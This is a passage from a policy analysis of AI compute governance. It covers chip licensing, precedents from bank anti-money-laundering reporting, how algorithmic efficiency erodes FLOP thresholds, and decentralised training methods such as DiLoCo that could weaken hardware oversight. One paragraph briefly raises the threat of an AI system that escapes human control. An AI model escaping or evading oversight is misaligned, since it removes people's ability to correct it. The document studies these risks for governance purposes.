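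Foster thinks tracking is not enough, because the Chip Security Act would let the government find a diverted chip but not turn it off. He plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and each chip would have to verify the licence before connecting. The bill would revive the half of his original plan that the Act left out, and it would require the kind of remote control that Nvidia rejected in 2025.

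## Anti-money-laundering rules as a precedent

Requiring cloud companies to check their customers copies a duty that American banks have had for decades. The history of that duty is the best available test of whether oversight of a few institutions stays limited to them. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander cites bank rules in defence of chip controls. He writes that his bank knows who sold him a $9.99 sandwich and would alert the government if the seller were Iranian, and he finds it bizarre that people accept this but object to keeping AI chips in secure datacentres. Critics can use the same history against him, because the bank rules also began as a narrow duty and then expanded.

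### From large cash payments to every account

Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970, out of concern that Americans were hiding criminal profits and untaxed income in cash and foreign accounts. The Act allows the Treasury to make banks keep records and report transactions, but it left the size threshold to the Treasury, which chose $10,000 in 1972. When a customer deposits or withdraws more than that in cash, the bank must send the government a *currency transaction report* naming the person who made the transaction.

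Bankers and some of their customers challenged the law, and the Supreme Court upheld it by six votes to three in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). The majority held that the government could require banks to report transactions they took part in. It did not decide whether the reports violated customers' rights, because none of the customers in the case had shown that they made cash transactions large enough to report. Justices Lewis Powell and Harry Blackmun, whose votes the majority needed, accepted the rule at $10,000 but warned in Powell's concurrence that extending it significantly would raise difficult constitutional questions.

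*United States v. Miller* (1976) went further. Federal agents investigating untaxed whiskey had used defective subpoenas to get Mitch Miller's cheques and deposit slips from his banks, which did not tell him. The Court held that the papers were the banks' business records and that Miller could not expect privacy in information he had shared with a bank, so the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, did not protect him. Congress restored some protection by statute in 1978 but exempted the reports that the Bank Secrecy Act requires.

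A cloud company's records of names, payments and chip-hours are much like bank records, so American customers probably cannot rely on the Constitution to keep them private. But in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply the reasoning in *Miller* to long-term location data held by mobile phone companies, so it might treat detailed logs of a customer's computing differently from billing records.

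The duties on banks kept growing, and a rule about large cash payments became a set of rules that affected practically every account holder. Some customers avoided the reports by making several deposits of just under $10,000, which banks call *structuring*, and in 1986 Congress made it a crime. In 1987 the Treasury told banks to add up each person's transactions over the day. In 1992 Congress authorised *suspicious activity reports*, which banks file, without telling the customer, when a transaction looks criminal. After the September 2001 attacks, the Patriot Act required banks to verify the identity of everybody who opened an account.

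The rules also spread abroad. The G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989, and RUSI's *Deep Impact?* dates the first version of its 40 recommendations to April 1990. Governments implemented them through their own laws. Ronald Pol's *Uncomfortable truths?* reports that nearly every country adopted the same template in less than three decades. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a common standard for datacentres, because the task force achieved it without a treaty. But a country that wanted looser rules for its own banks would have to break with the rest of the world.

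### What the reports achieve

The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, had about 335,000 registered filers in the 2025 fiscal year. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 21.5 million currency reports and 4.8 million suspicious activity reports, together about 72,000 a day.

Investigators open few of the currency reports. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 167 million of them in *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024). Law enforcement agencies opened 5.4 per cent through FinCEN's search portal between 2014 and 2023. Some agencies also hold copies in their own systems, but even with those included, agencies opened less than 3 per cent during 2023. These figures are imperfect measures of use. One system counts a report as opened whenever it appears on a page,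 while the portal does not count reports that an investigator reads only in a list of search results.

Nobody knows what share of reports leads to an investigation, because only about 13 per cent of agencies track their use of currency reports. The criminal investigation division of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the tax agency, does track its use. It traced about 35 cases a year to currency reports between 2020 and 2022, or roughly one case for every half a million reports that banks and other businesses filed.

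The case that the rules work rests mainly on investigators' use of the reports once they have a suspect. FinCEN records that 88.6 per cent of the criminal cases the IRS opened in 2025 had a report about the main suspect, and that 11.7 per cent of IRS investigations began with a report, usually a suspicious activity report. Of the 1,394 refund fraud cases the IRS investigated over three years, involving an alleged $2.9 billion, 99 per cent had a related report. At the FBI, reports are linked to 47.6 per cent of active investigations in its programme on organised crime and drugs, and to 15.1 per cent in international terrorism. Officials told GAO that the rules help even when criminals avoid them, because splitting up deposits makes the criminals conspicuous in another way.

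A link between a suspect and a report does not prove that the report helped. Nearly 11 million business customers appeared in currency reports in 2023 alone, which means many honest business owners would be linked to a report too. In GAO's survey, 91 per cent of agencies called currency reports important, but 64 per cent said they could have worked about as efficiently with suspicious activity reports.

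Evidence that the rules reduce crime is much weaker. Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) estimates that they affect less than 0.1 per cent of criminal finances. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes the figures behind this estimate: authorities recover about $3 billion a year out of $3 trillion, and compliance costs businesses more than $300 billion. Pol concedes that the data are poorly validated, and money recovered is a narrow measure because it omits convictions and deterred crimes. An earlier survey, Michael Levi and Peter Reuter's *Money Laundering* (2006), concluded more cautiously that the available data weakly suggested the rules had no major effect on crime, although they helped to prosecute some offenders who would otherwise have escaped.

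Later work has not settled whether the rules reduce laundering. *Dirty Money and Policy Gaps* (El Khoury, 2026), a book review in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, reports that criminal money still amounts to roughly 2 to 5 per cent of world output. That estimate is old and rough, so the fact that it has hardly changed is poor evidence either way. *How strong are international standards in practice?* (Nershi, 2025) attributes the uncertainty to persistent gaps in the data. After half a century, investigators value the reports, but nobody has shown that they make laundering much rarer.

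### A threshold that nobody adjusted

The $10,000 threshold has not changed since 1972. GAO calculates that $10,000 in 1972 was equivalent to about $72,880 in 2023. If prices have since risen by 3 per cent a year, the equivalent in 2026 is about $80,000. If the threshold had kept pace with prices, the number of reports would have been at least 90 per cent lower in every year since 2014.

In real terms, today's threshold catches transactions an eighth as large as the original did. *Reducing BSA Compliance Obligations* (2025), by the law firm McGuireWoods, compares it to a threshold of about $1,200 half a century ago. This drop in real value happened without a vote and is arguably the significant extension that Powell warned about.

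A fixed FLOP threshold would reach smaller actors in the same way, but much faster. According to Astral Codex Ten, the price of AI computing falls by 30 per cent a year. At that rate, it drops to about an eighth in six years, whereas the dollar took 54 years to lose as much of its value. If renting chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP costs $100 million now and rents follow the price of hardware, the same run would cost about $12 million after six years and $1.4 million after twelve. A run of 10^23 FLOP would cost a thousandth as much, falling from $100,000 to about $1,400 over the same twelve years, and a rule at that level would cover hobbyists.

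The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP already has this problem. Ansari points out that it is static, and that the AI Act lets the Commission update it but contains no formula for doing so.

However, regulators have a better reason to keep a FLOP threshold fixed than a dollar threshold. Ten thousand dollars in cash is less remarkable than it was in 1972, so a smaller share of the people who handle it deserve attention. A training run of 10^26 FLOP does not become less dangerous as it gets cheaper, and better training methods may make it more dangerous. A regulator who believes that models of this size could cause mass harm would want to know about the smaller companies that can now afford to train them. The drawback is that the scheme would then cover more people every year.

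### Penalties that reward too many reports

Banks have an incentive to file useless reports, because filing one costs little compared with the fine they risk by missing a report. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties on three businesses, including TD Bank, in the 2025 fiscal year. GAO derives a cost of about $3.40 per currency report from FinCEN's own estimates, though some banks and credit unions estimate $10 to $81. If a report costs $80 and failing to file one that the authorities wanted costs $1 million, a bank should file whenever the chance that they want it is above 1 in 12,500, as it is for almost any unusual transaction.

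In a June 2026 letter to FinCEN, lawmakers put the cost of complying with anti-money-laundering rules at $59 billion a year and said the money went into "liability mitigation" instead of finding criminals (Orrick, 2026).

AI developers would have a similar incentive to report every minor incident. But with a few dozen developers, officials could read each report and tell a company that it was sending too much. Chip sellers are more likely to behave like banks. An exporter who is held responsible for gaps in a datacentre's customer records, as under the American rule of November 2026, will ask for files on customers who are far below the limit.

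### Evasion that prompts wider rules

The ban on structuring and the duty to add up a day's transactions were responses to evasion, and both led banks to collect more information about small customers. A bank cannot add up somebody's deposits unless it knows who made them. One large bank told GAO that it records the identity of anyone who deposits $500 or more in cash, in case the day's total passes $10,000. Other banks do this for every cash transaction. Some customers split a deposit only because they dislike giving personal details, and banks may then have to report them for suspected structuring. Financial institutions reported more than 900,000 cases of structuring each year from 2019 to 2023.

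Criminals also changed their methods. *The effect of anti-money laundering policies* finds that launderers in the criminal networks it examined used foreigners and companies significantly more after the EU announced a stricter directive in 2015. Criminals in the United States used shell companies in similar ways, and Congress responded by requiring companies to report who owned them.

Compute customers who split a training run among several cloud providers would put the same pressure on regulators. The bank that starts collecting data at $500 does so at a twentieth of its $10,000 legal limit. Compute equal to a twentieth of a 10^26 FLOP limit would still cost about $5 million to rent, but a twentieth of a 10^23 FLOP limit would cost about $5,000, which a student with a grant could spend.

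### New uses for old records

Congress wanted the bank reports for criminal, tax and regulatory investigations, which was already a broad purpose, and it added terrorism after 2001. FinCEN's priorities for 2025 included drug cartels, Iranian oil smuggling, fraud and the sexual exploitation of children. Each of these is a good reason to look at the records, and adding another use takes little extra work once banks have collected them.

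By 2025, FinCEN had given 464 law enforcement, regulatory and national security agencies access to its search tool. Some federal agencies also connect their own systems to the data, and together they all ran more than 63.9 million searches that year. GAO found that nine agencies had agreements to download the reports in bulk as of March 2023, and that FinCEN did not track what they did with their copies. Until a system change in June 2024, FinCEN's policy was to keep currency reports accessible indefinitely.

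A register of large chip owners would be of little help to the police, but trade negotiators, tax officials and competition regulators might find it useful, and so would foreign spies. The harm would fall on the companies. A central list of everybody who rents a modest amount of computing, with identity documents attached, would be far more like FinCEN's database, and police forces would have good reasons to ask for it.

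### Dozens of developers against millions of account holders

The strongest reply to the precedent is that compute rules would cover far fewer parties. FinCEN has 335,000 filers, not counting their customers, whereas a threshold of 10^26 FLOP currently covers at most tens of developers. Even a register pooled across cloud companies to enforce a limit of 10^23 FLOP might hold only around 100,000 customers, on the rough assumptions used for cloud providers above. That is about 1 per cent of the number of businesses named in a single year's currency reports.

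The two kinds of report also differ in content. A currency report has 57 fields, including the person's name, address and taxpayer number. Banks filled in the person's gender on 77 per cent of the forms they filed between 2019 and 2023, although most agencies told GAO that they rarely or never used that information. A report on a training run gives the name of a company and the amount of computing it used.

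Compute oversight should also be easier to enforce. A money launderer can switch from cash to gold, cryptocurrency or false invoices, and each payment is hidden among billions of legitimate ones. A developer has no comparable substitute for AI chips, and the projects that matter most are enormous, which makes them harder to hide. But financial regulators can miss most laundering and still do some good, because each conviction helps. If a single dangerous model could cause a catastrophe, compute oversight would need a far higher success rate than anyone has achieved against laundering.

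### When the rules became narrower

Governments sometimes roll back oversight. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small companies to report their owners to FinCEN. The law met lawsuits and heavy opposition from industry, and Accounting Today's *FinCEN reduced access to beneficial ownership information* notes that groups such as the National Federation of Independent Business have sought the deletion of reports already filed. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted about 99 per cent of the entities the law had covered. GAO (2026) found that searches of the ownership data by six federal agencies had already fallen sharply in October 2024 and generally stayed low until March 2026. Three of the six left the pilot programme. Officials now have almost no federal register they can use to check whether two cloud customers share an American owner.

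In November 2026 FinCEN also dropped a six-year-old plan to lower the threshold from $3,000 to $250 for collecting identifying information on international payments (EconoTimes, *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal*, 2026).

The cash threshold may rise next. The *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2026), which a House committee sent to the full chamber in March, would raise it to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years. The Senate's *STREAMLINE Act* contains the same figure. GAO calculates that even a $20,000 threshold would have cut the number of reports in 2023 by 65 per cent. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that his department was also considering higher thresholds, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). But $30,000 is less than half the original threshold in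 today's money, so the House bill would make permanent most of the expansion in coverage that inflation caused.

Since early 2025, however, FinCEN has ordered money-changers, cheque-cashers and similar businesses along the Mexican border to report smaller cash transactions. Its September 2026 order applies to transactions of $1,000 or more in parts of Texas and New Mexico, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026). People who need to cash a cheque or send money home face more reporting, while companies are exempt from naming their owners.

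Compute rules would apply to a few rich companies, which are better placed to fight oversight than bank customers were. Biden's reporting rules for AI developers lasted only fifteen months. A compute regime could become too weak as easily as it could spread too far, and both could happen if large developers won exemptions while cloud companies kept files on small customers.

### Writing the limits into a compute law

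The most useful protection would be a threshold that adjusts automatically. Sastry and colleagues want regulators to review compute thresholds every year, but regulators can easily neglect such reviews. Congress told the Treasury to review the cash threshold by January 2022. GAO found no report in July 2024, and the House bill of March 2026 would order the Treasury to carry out the same reviews again.

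A compute law could instead raise its threshold automatically each year in line with the largest known training runs, unless the regulator published a reason for holding it down. This would keep the regulated group small by default while letting the regulator respond if smaller models became more dangerous. The House bill's five-year interval would be too long for computing. If the price of computing fell by 30 per cent a year, it would drop by more than 80 per cent in that time.

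An expiry date restrains an agency only if somebody else has to approve the renewal. FinCEN's border orders last at most 180 days, but FinCEN has kept renewing them for well over a year. For compute, the legislature could vote every few years on whether to continue the rules, and any lower threshold could lapse unless legislators confirmed it.

The statute has to include limits on reuse from the start, since *Miller* suggests that courts may not impose them. The law could allow the records to be used only to prevent catastrophic AI risks and enforce the compute rules, and not for tax, immigration or ordinary criminal investigations. Other agencies would send the regulator specific queries instead of receiving copies of the register, so that a court or an inspector could check every search. The regulator would delete cloud customers' records after a year or two, unless it had an investigation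 open.

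## Falling training costs from better algorithms

A fixed FLOP threshold becomes less effective as chips get cheaper, much as inflation eroded the banks' $10,000 threshold. Developers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations, which can weaken the threshold much faster. *Algorithmic efficiency* is how little compute a training method needs to reach a given level of capability, and how long hardware oversight can work depends heavily on how fast this efficiency improves.

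*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives an early example of falling training costs. Training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test, with 93 per cent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Better chips and better software both contributed to the saving.

### Where the gains come from

Some gains come from a model's *architecture*, the arrangement of calculations inside it. In the late 2010s developers began to replace the LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time, with the transformer, which takes in a whole passage at once. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes an experiment in which researchers trained both at several sizes. A modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Extrapolating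 to 10^23 FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000 times, although none of the experiments went beyond 10^18 FLOP.

Better training methods help too. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that developers had been building models too large for the amount of data they used, and that a smaller model trained on more data would perform better for the same compute. Fixing this and switching to transformers account for most of the 20,000-fold gain. More recently, developers have trained models to reason through a problem before answering. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early versions of this training improved performance on difficult science and mathematics questions as much as roughly ten times the training compute would have.

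Developers also choose their data more carefully. They filter out poor text, pay experts to write examples, and use existing models to generate more. In *distillation*, they train a small model to imitate a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the stronger model's capabilities and needed 3 per cent of the compute. The 3 per cent excludes the compute used to train the stronger model, so distillation is a way to copy an existing capability with little additional compute.

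Nobody has established how much each of these contributes. The Epoch AI essay notes that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart. If efficiency had improved tenfold every year, the newer model would be a million times as efficient, yet the two use fairly similar algorithms. The essay suggests that better data explains much of this discrepancy and that some improvements help more in larger runs, but it expresses doubt that these explanations fully account for it.

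### Estimates from 3 to 60 times a year

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by choosing a test score and finding the least compute a model needed to reach it each year. The answer depends on the score they choose. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that better algorithms look unimportant if the target is easy, because early developers could reach it by adding compute, but seem to explain nearly everything if it is hard, because the early methods might have needed an almost unlimited amount.

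The best-known estimate, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and others, 2024), is that the compute needed to reach a given performance falls about threefold a year. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the estimate is based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and corresponds to a halving every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. It covers only *pre-training*, the main stage of training on large amounts of data, and leaves out later stages, such as training a model to reason.

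Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into a single capability score and assumes that

C = k log F + b

where C is the score, F is the training compute, k is how much the score rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same score with compute smaller by a factor of e^(Δb/k). The researchers estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each generation shared a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the factor is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

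The result is fragile because it rests on only twelve models. Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4 and Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the estimates range from 1 (no progress) to 50. The sample also excludes models known to be distilled, which makes sense for measuring progress at the frontier but leaves out one of the cheapest ways to catch up.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) directly measures how fast the compute needed to reach a given score falls. For each of a series of scores, it fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that successively set a record for reaching that score with the least compute. The median improvement across the scores was sixteenfold a year, and an average that gave more weight to the scores with the best data was about sixtyfold. The paper's overall estimate is twentyfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure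 lies between 2 and 200.

A critic in the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that the individual results were too erratic to trust, ranging from about 2 to 30,000 times a year depending on the score. Developers may also have tuned newer models to do well on the tests. But the critic agreed that threefold a year was too low for catching up. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The author expected somebody to match its score within a year using a twentieth of that, and the critic expected about a thirteenth.

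The choice of which models to count may explain much of the difference between the published estimates. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses data on 809 models. The compute needed for a modest score on a test of knowledge and reasoning fell 50-fold among major developers and almost 8,000-fold when small ones were included. If each fall took the full 26 months from January 2023, when a model first reached the score, to the end of the data, the yearly rates were about 6-fold and 60-fold.

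Some evidence points to slower progress. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examined about 7,000 versions of models and estimated the best score achievable on each of six tests with a given amount of pre-training compute. On four of the tests, curves fitted to older models also described newer ones, with errors below 2 per cent. On mathematics, however, the best score for a given amount of compute kept rising. The stable results on the four tests are hard to reconcile with a sixtyfold yearly gain on every kind of task. The Epoch AI essay gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50.

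### How long a threshold lasts

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. After a thousandfold improvement in efficiency, it would take 10^23 FLOP, or about 32 H100s running for 90 days. If efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, reaching that point takes ln 1000 ÷ ln r years. The table also shows when a single H100 could train the capability in 90 days, which requires the compute needed to fall to about 3 × 10^21 FLOP.

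The last column also accounts for cheaper hardware. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reports that the amount of computing a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. Renting the chips for a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs at least $100 million, and the column shows when the same capability would cost $100,000.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until 32 H100s are enough | Years until one H100 is enough | Years until the cost falls from $100 million to $100,000 |
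|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 6.3 | 9.4 | 4.6 |
| 6 times | 3.9 | 5.8 | 3.1 |
| 16 times | 2.5 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| 60 times | 1.7 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

A legal threshold would stop working sooner than this. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for training threefold a year, a model that takes 10^27 FLOP today would fall below California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP after 2.1 years. If they cut it sixtyfold a year, that would happen after seven months.

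The table assumes that each rate stays constant while the compute needed falls a thousandfold or more, which nobody has tested. The faster rates also describe developers catching up with a capability that somebody else has already reached. These developers can distil a stronger model, and they know that the goal is achievable. If a ban had kept everybody from training the dangerous model, there would be nothing to imitate, so progress towards it would probably be closer to the slower rates and the ban would stay effective for longer.

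A cap on compute would slow progress further if efficiency gains depend on scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only developers who have enough compute to use them, so capabilities eventually stop improving if compute stops growing. But the paper also suggests that researchers may have found mainly large-scale methods because they kept getting more compute. Under a cap, they would have strong reasons to look for methods that work on small clusters, and nobody knows how many such methods exist.

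### Wider access and a higher frontier

Greater efficiency changes what everybody can do, including the largest developers. Pilz and colleagues distinguish an *access effect*, in which more people can afford to train a model of a given capability, from a *performance effect*, in which a given budget buys a more capable model. They took the distinction from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applied it to the amount of data a developer needs.

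Suppose a large company, a medium-sized firm and an individual all want a new capability that none of them can yet afford. As training becomes more efficient, the company can afford it first, then the firm and finally the individual. By then, the company has used the same improvements to build something much better. Those who spend less than the leader therefore get each capability later, and the gap closes only if extra capability stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits, for instance, have been more than 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget no longer buys a meaningful advantage.

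The leaders also increase the compute they use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that compute for the largest training runs is growing about fivefold a year. At the sixfold rate, efficiency takes 3.9 years to improve a thousandfold. If compute kept growing fivefold a year over that time, the largest runs would use about 500 times as much as today's. The supply of chips and electricity may not allow this, but the leaders would stay far ahead even with much slower growth.

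Mertens and colleagues found that the compute behind the best-performing model in their data rose almost 5,000-fold, and that differences in compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier. Over the same period, much smaller models reached scores that had once required large ones. The researchers conclude that no company or country is likely to keep a lead without access to more compute.

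Control of large clusters can therefore hold back the most advanced models while the capabilities of earlier ones spread. Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities to appear first in the models of the largest spenders, and they claim that overseeing those spenders addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time". The table gives a rough idea of how long that might be, provided nobody publishes or steals the original model's parameters.

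### When the lead stops mattering

Whether controlling the frontier is enough depends on whether a model's danger comes from being more capable than everyone else's models or from what it can do regardless of what others have.

The danger from hacking often depends on how attackers' models compare with defenders'. If defenders have better models, they can find and repair software flaws before attackers exploit them. A model that could break into most computers in 2026 might be almost harmless by 2030 if people install the repairs. The performance effect helps here because responsible developers with more compute stay ahead.

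A model that could reliably guide a beginner through making a pandemic virus would remain dangerous however good the leading models became. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable model for predicting how proteins behave might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. Testing and manufacturing a treatment also take months, and more compute does little to shorten that.

The same could be true of a system that escapes control. A stronger model is a useful defence only if people can control it, so the leader's advantage offers no protection if nobody knows how. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) adds models that cannot cause a catastrophe themselves but can speed up AI research enough to produce one that can.

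Specialised models make dangers that depend on absolute capability harder to control, because some of these models never needed much compute. Pilz and colleagues cite the predecessor of AlphaFold 2, which took about 10^20 FLOP to train. One H100 could do that in about three days.

### Compute as a measure of danger

Critics doubt that training compute was ever a good guide to risk. In 2024 the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing" (quoted in Ansari). She called fixed thresholds shortsighted and expected them to fail.

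Developers can build a highly capable model without crossing a compute threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four methods that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding a model that has already been trained, and spending more compute each time the model runs. According to Ansari, fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used in the original training.

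Data from Mertens and colleagues support part of Hooker's argument. Across all 809 models, training compute explained only 32 per cent of the variation in scores. Even among models by the same developer from the same period, the most efficient tenth got at least 41 times as much performance from each operation as the least efficient tenth. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP could therefore match one trained with 4 × 10^26, even though only the second would cross California's threshold.

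Defenders of thresholds reply that a rule needs something officials can measure. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that imperfect measures are often easier to administer and more predictable for companies, but that regulators must be able to change them. It cites pre-training compute as a measure that went wrong. *Beyond Training* reports that even scholars sympathetic to thresholds want regulators to combine them with capability tests and monitoring after release.

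This is a better defence of a threshold that determines which developers have to answer questions than of one that determines which models are legal, since a mistake about who has to answer questions only means some paperwork for a harmless company. Compute is also most informative at the frontier, where it explains most of the difference between models. As regulators lower a threshold, they cover more developers using a measure that is less informative about each of them.

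### What regulators can do, and whom it affects

Regulators could lower the threshold as training requires less compute. By the earlier rough figures for cloud customers, a cut from 10^26 to 10^23 FLOP would expand a pooled register from hundreds of names to perhaps 100,000. A threshold of 3 × 10^21 FLOP would cover students and hobbyists, because renting the chips for a run could cost as little as $3,000. Barnett expects compute-based control to become infeasible at some point, for example if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Governments that still wanted to prevent such training would have to monitor what people did on their own computers, as in Bostrom's version of universal surveillance.

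Governments could instead keep the threshold where it is and let older capabilities spread, without reducing ordinary people's privacy. A threshold that rises with the largest runs, as the comparison with bank reporting suggested, would let them spread by design. Allowing this suits dangers that fade as defenders improve, but it would be reckless for a capability that stays dangerous however much technology advances, unless other defences were ready. It may also only postpone the loss of privacy, since a government that had just suffered an attack would probably demand much more surveillance than one that was planning ahead.

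Regulating models by capability would avoid using compute as a measure of danger. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already have policies that require stronger safeguards when a model shows certain abilities. Testers can examine a model without learning anything about its users, but they have to know that it exists, and a small group that trains one in secret will not volunteer it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that company policies and compute thresholds barely address who may obtain a dangerous capability. Filling that gap would require checking the identity and purpose of some users, so regulating capability can shift the intrusion from developers to their customers.

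A rule could also apply to developers according to their revenue or their spending on AI, as New York's heavier duties do. Such a rule would still cover large companies as algorithms improved, and it would cover hardly any private individuals. It would include the developers likely to reach new capabilities first, but miss a small laboratory or criminal group that reproduced older capabilities.

The remaining option is to slow the improvement of algorithms. Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions on AI research to restrain AI for more than a few months. Enforcing them would probably mean monitoring named researchers, as under MIRI's draft treaty. He warns that these restrictions would be far less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves, because anyone running such a system could make progress without hiring researchers whom inspectors could interview.

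## Training spread across many sites

Better algorithms reduce the number of operations that a training run needs. Some also reduce the data that chips must send one another, which lets developers train one model at several sites at once. This weakens the claim that governments can find and withhold large-scale computing, because the estimate of 32,000 chips and 45 megawatts for a run of 10^26 FLOP assumed a single cluster.

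*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) separates two arrangements that policy writers often confuse. In *distributed training*, one organisation trains a single model across several distant sites. In *decentralised training*, many independent participants pool their hardware over the internet, with no central organisation coordinating them. The techniques are largely the same, but a regulator can contact a company that links its own datacentres, while there may be no one to contact when the participants are strangers in twenty countries.

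### Why training needs fast links

When several groups of chips train a model together, each group usually holds its own copy and calculates how the parameters should change to better fit a different set of examples. The groups then average their changes and apply the average to every copy before the next step, so that the copies don't diverge into different models. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the chips update one another several times a second.

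The data that sites exchange at each training step is about as large as the model, which makes ordinary internet connections too slow. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses the example of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters that needed about 235,000 steps. At a typical household upload speed of 60 megabits a second, one exchange would take eight days and the whole run about 5,000 years.

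DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", is a method published in 2023 that makes the exchanges much rarer:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own data for up to 500 steps without contacting the others.
3. Each site calculates the total change in its parameters since the start.
4. The sites average these totals, update their copies and begin again.

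Sending one total instead of 500 separate changes cuts the traffic 500-fold, with only a small loss of quality in the original experiments. Developers can cut traffic further by rounding the numbers, or by sending only the largest changes and saving the rest for a later exchange.

These methods undermine the proposal to slow the links between groups of chips so that the chips can serve users but not train large models. In the earlier example of a trillion-parameter model, a 33-minute exchange after every step added about 230 days to the run. With one exchange every 100 steps, the delay would be a little over two days. Regulators would need a far tighter limit, which would be more likely to obstruct legitimate work.

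### Companies that link their own datacentres

The largest developers already train models across more than one datacentre. Kryś and colleagues cite OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples. Developers do this mainly because it is hard to get several gigawatts of electricity in one place. Nvidia tested a 340-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 chips divided between two sites 1,000 km apart, and training ran at over 96 per cent of its speed in a single datacentre. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) presents a newer Google DeepMind method that needs less bandwidth and handles hardware failures better.

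Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, about 100 times the size of Grok 4's. It would use 3.7 million chips at 23 sites in the eastern United States and draw 10 gigawatts. The sites would exchange data after every step over 4,800 km of dedicated fibre, with 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the datacentres.

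A project like this would be hard to hide. The smallest site in the sketch has 300 megawatts, and the owner would have to buy millions of chips and get permission to lay cables across several states. A rule can cover it by adding up all the compute one developer uses, much as the American rule on remote access already combines datacentres that share work. Training spread across smaller sites is a bigger problem because those sites are harder to find.

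### What people have trained over the internet

Decentralised projects are far smaller. Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion parameters, is among the largest. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run that anybody with suitable hardware could join or leave, with rewards paid through a blockchain network called Bittensor. At least 70 participants contributed, and the system used up to 20 of them in each round. They trained separately for 20 minutes, then paused for about 70 seconds to combine their changes.

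Covenant-72B was roughly as good as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained conventionally and released in 2023. It scored 67.1 per cent on a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6 for Meta's model, but did worse on several other tests.

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, a word or piece of a word. Covenant-72B used about 1.1 trillion tokens, so the total was:

6 × 72.7 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP

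This is about a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4, a twentieth of the EU's threshold and less than 1 per cent of California's. But MIRI's draft treaty would have required the participants to show inspectors their code and data.

0G Labs (2026), a company with a rival system, claims in a press release that it trained a model of 107 billion parameters in July 2025. Parameters measure a model's size, not the computing used to train it. A smaller run may matter more for oversight. Brukhman (2026) reports in *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race*, an advocate's essay, that the start-up Pluralis trained an 8-billion-parameter model in June 2026 on thousands of processors of different types, including consumer graphics cards.

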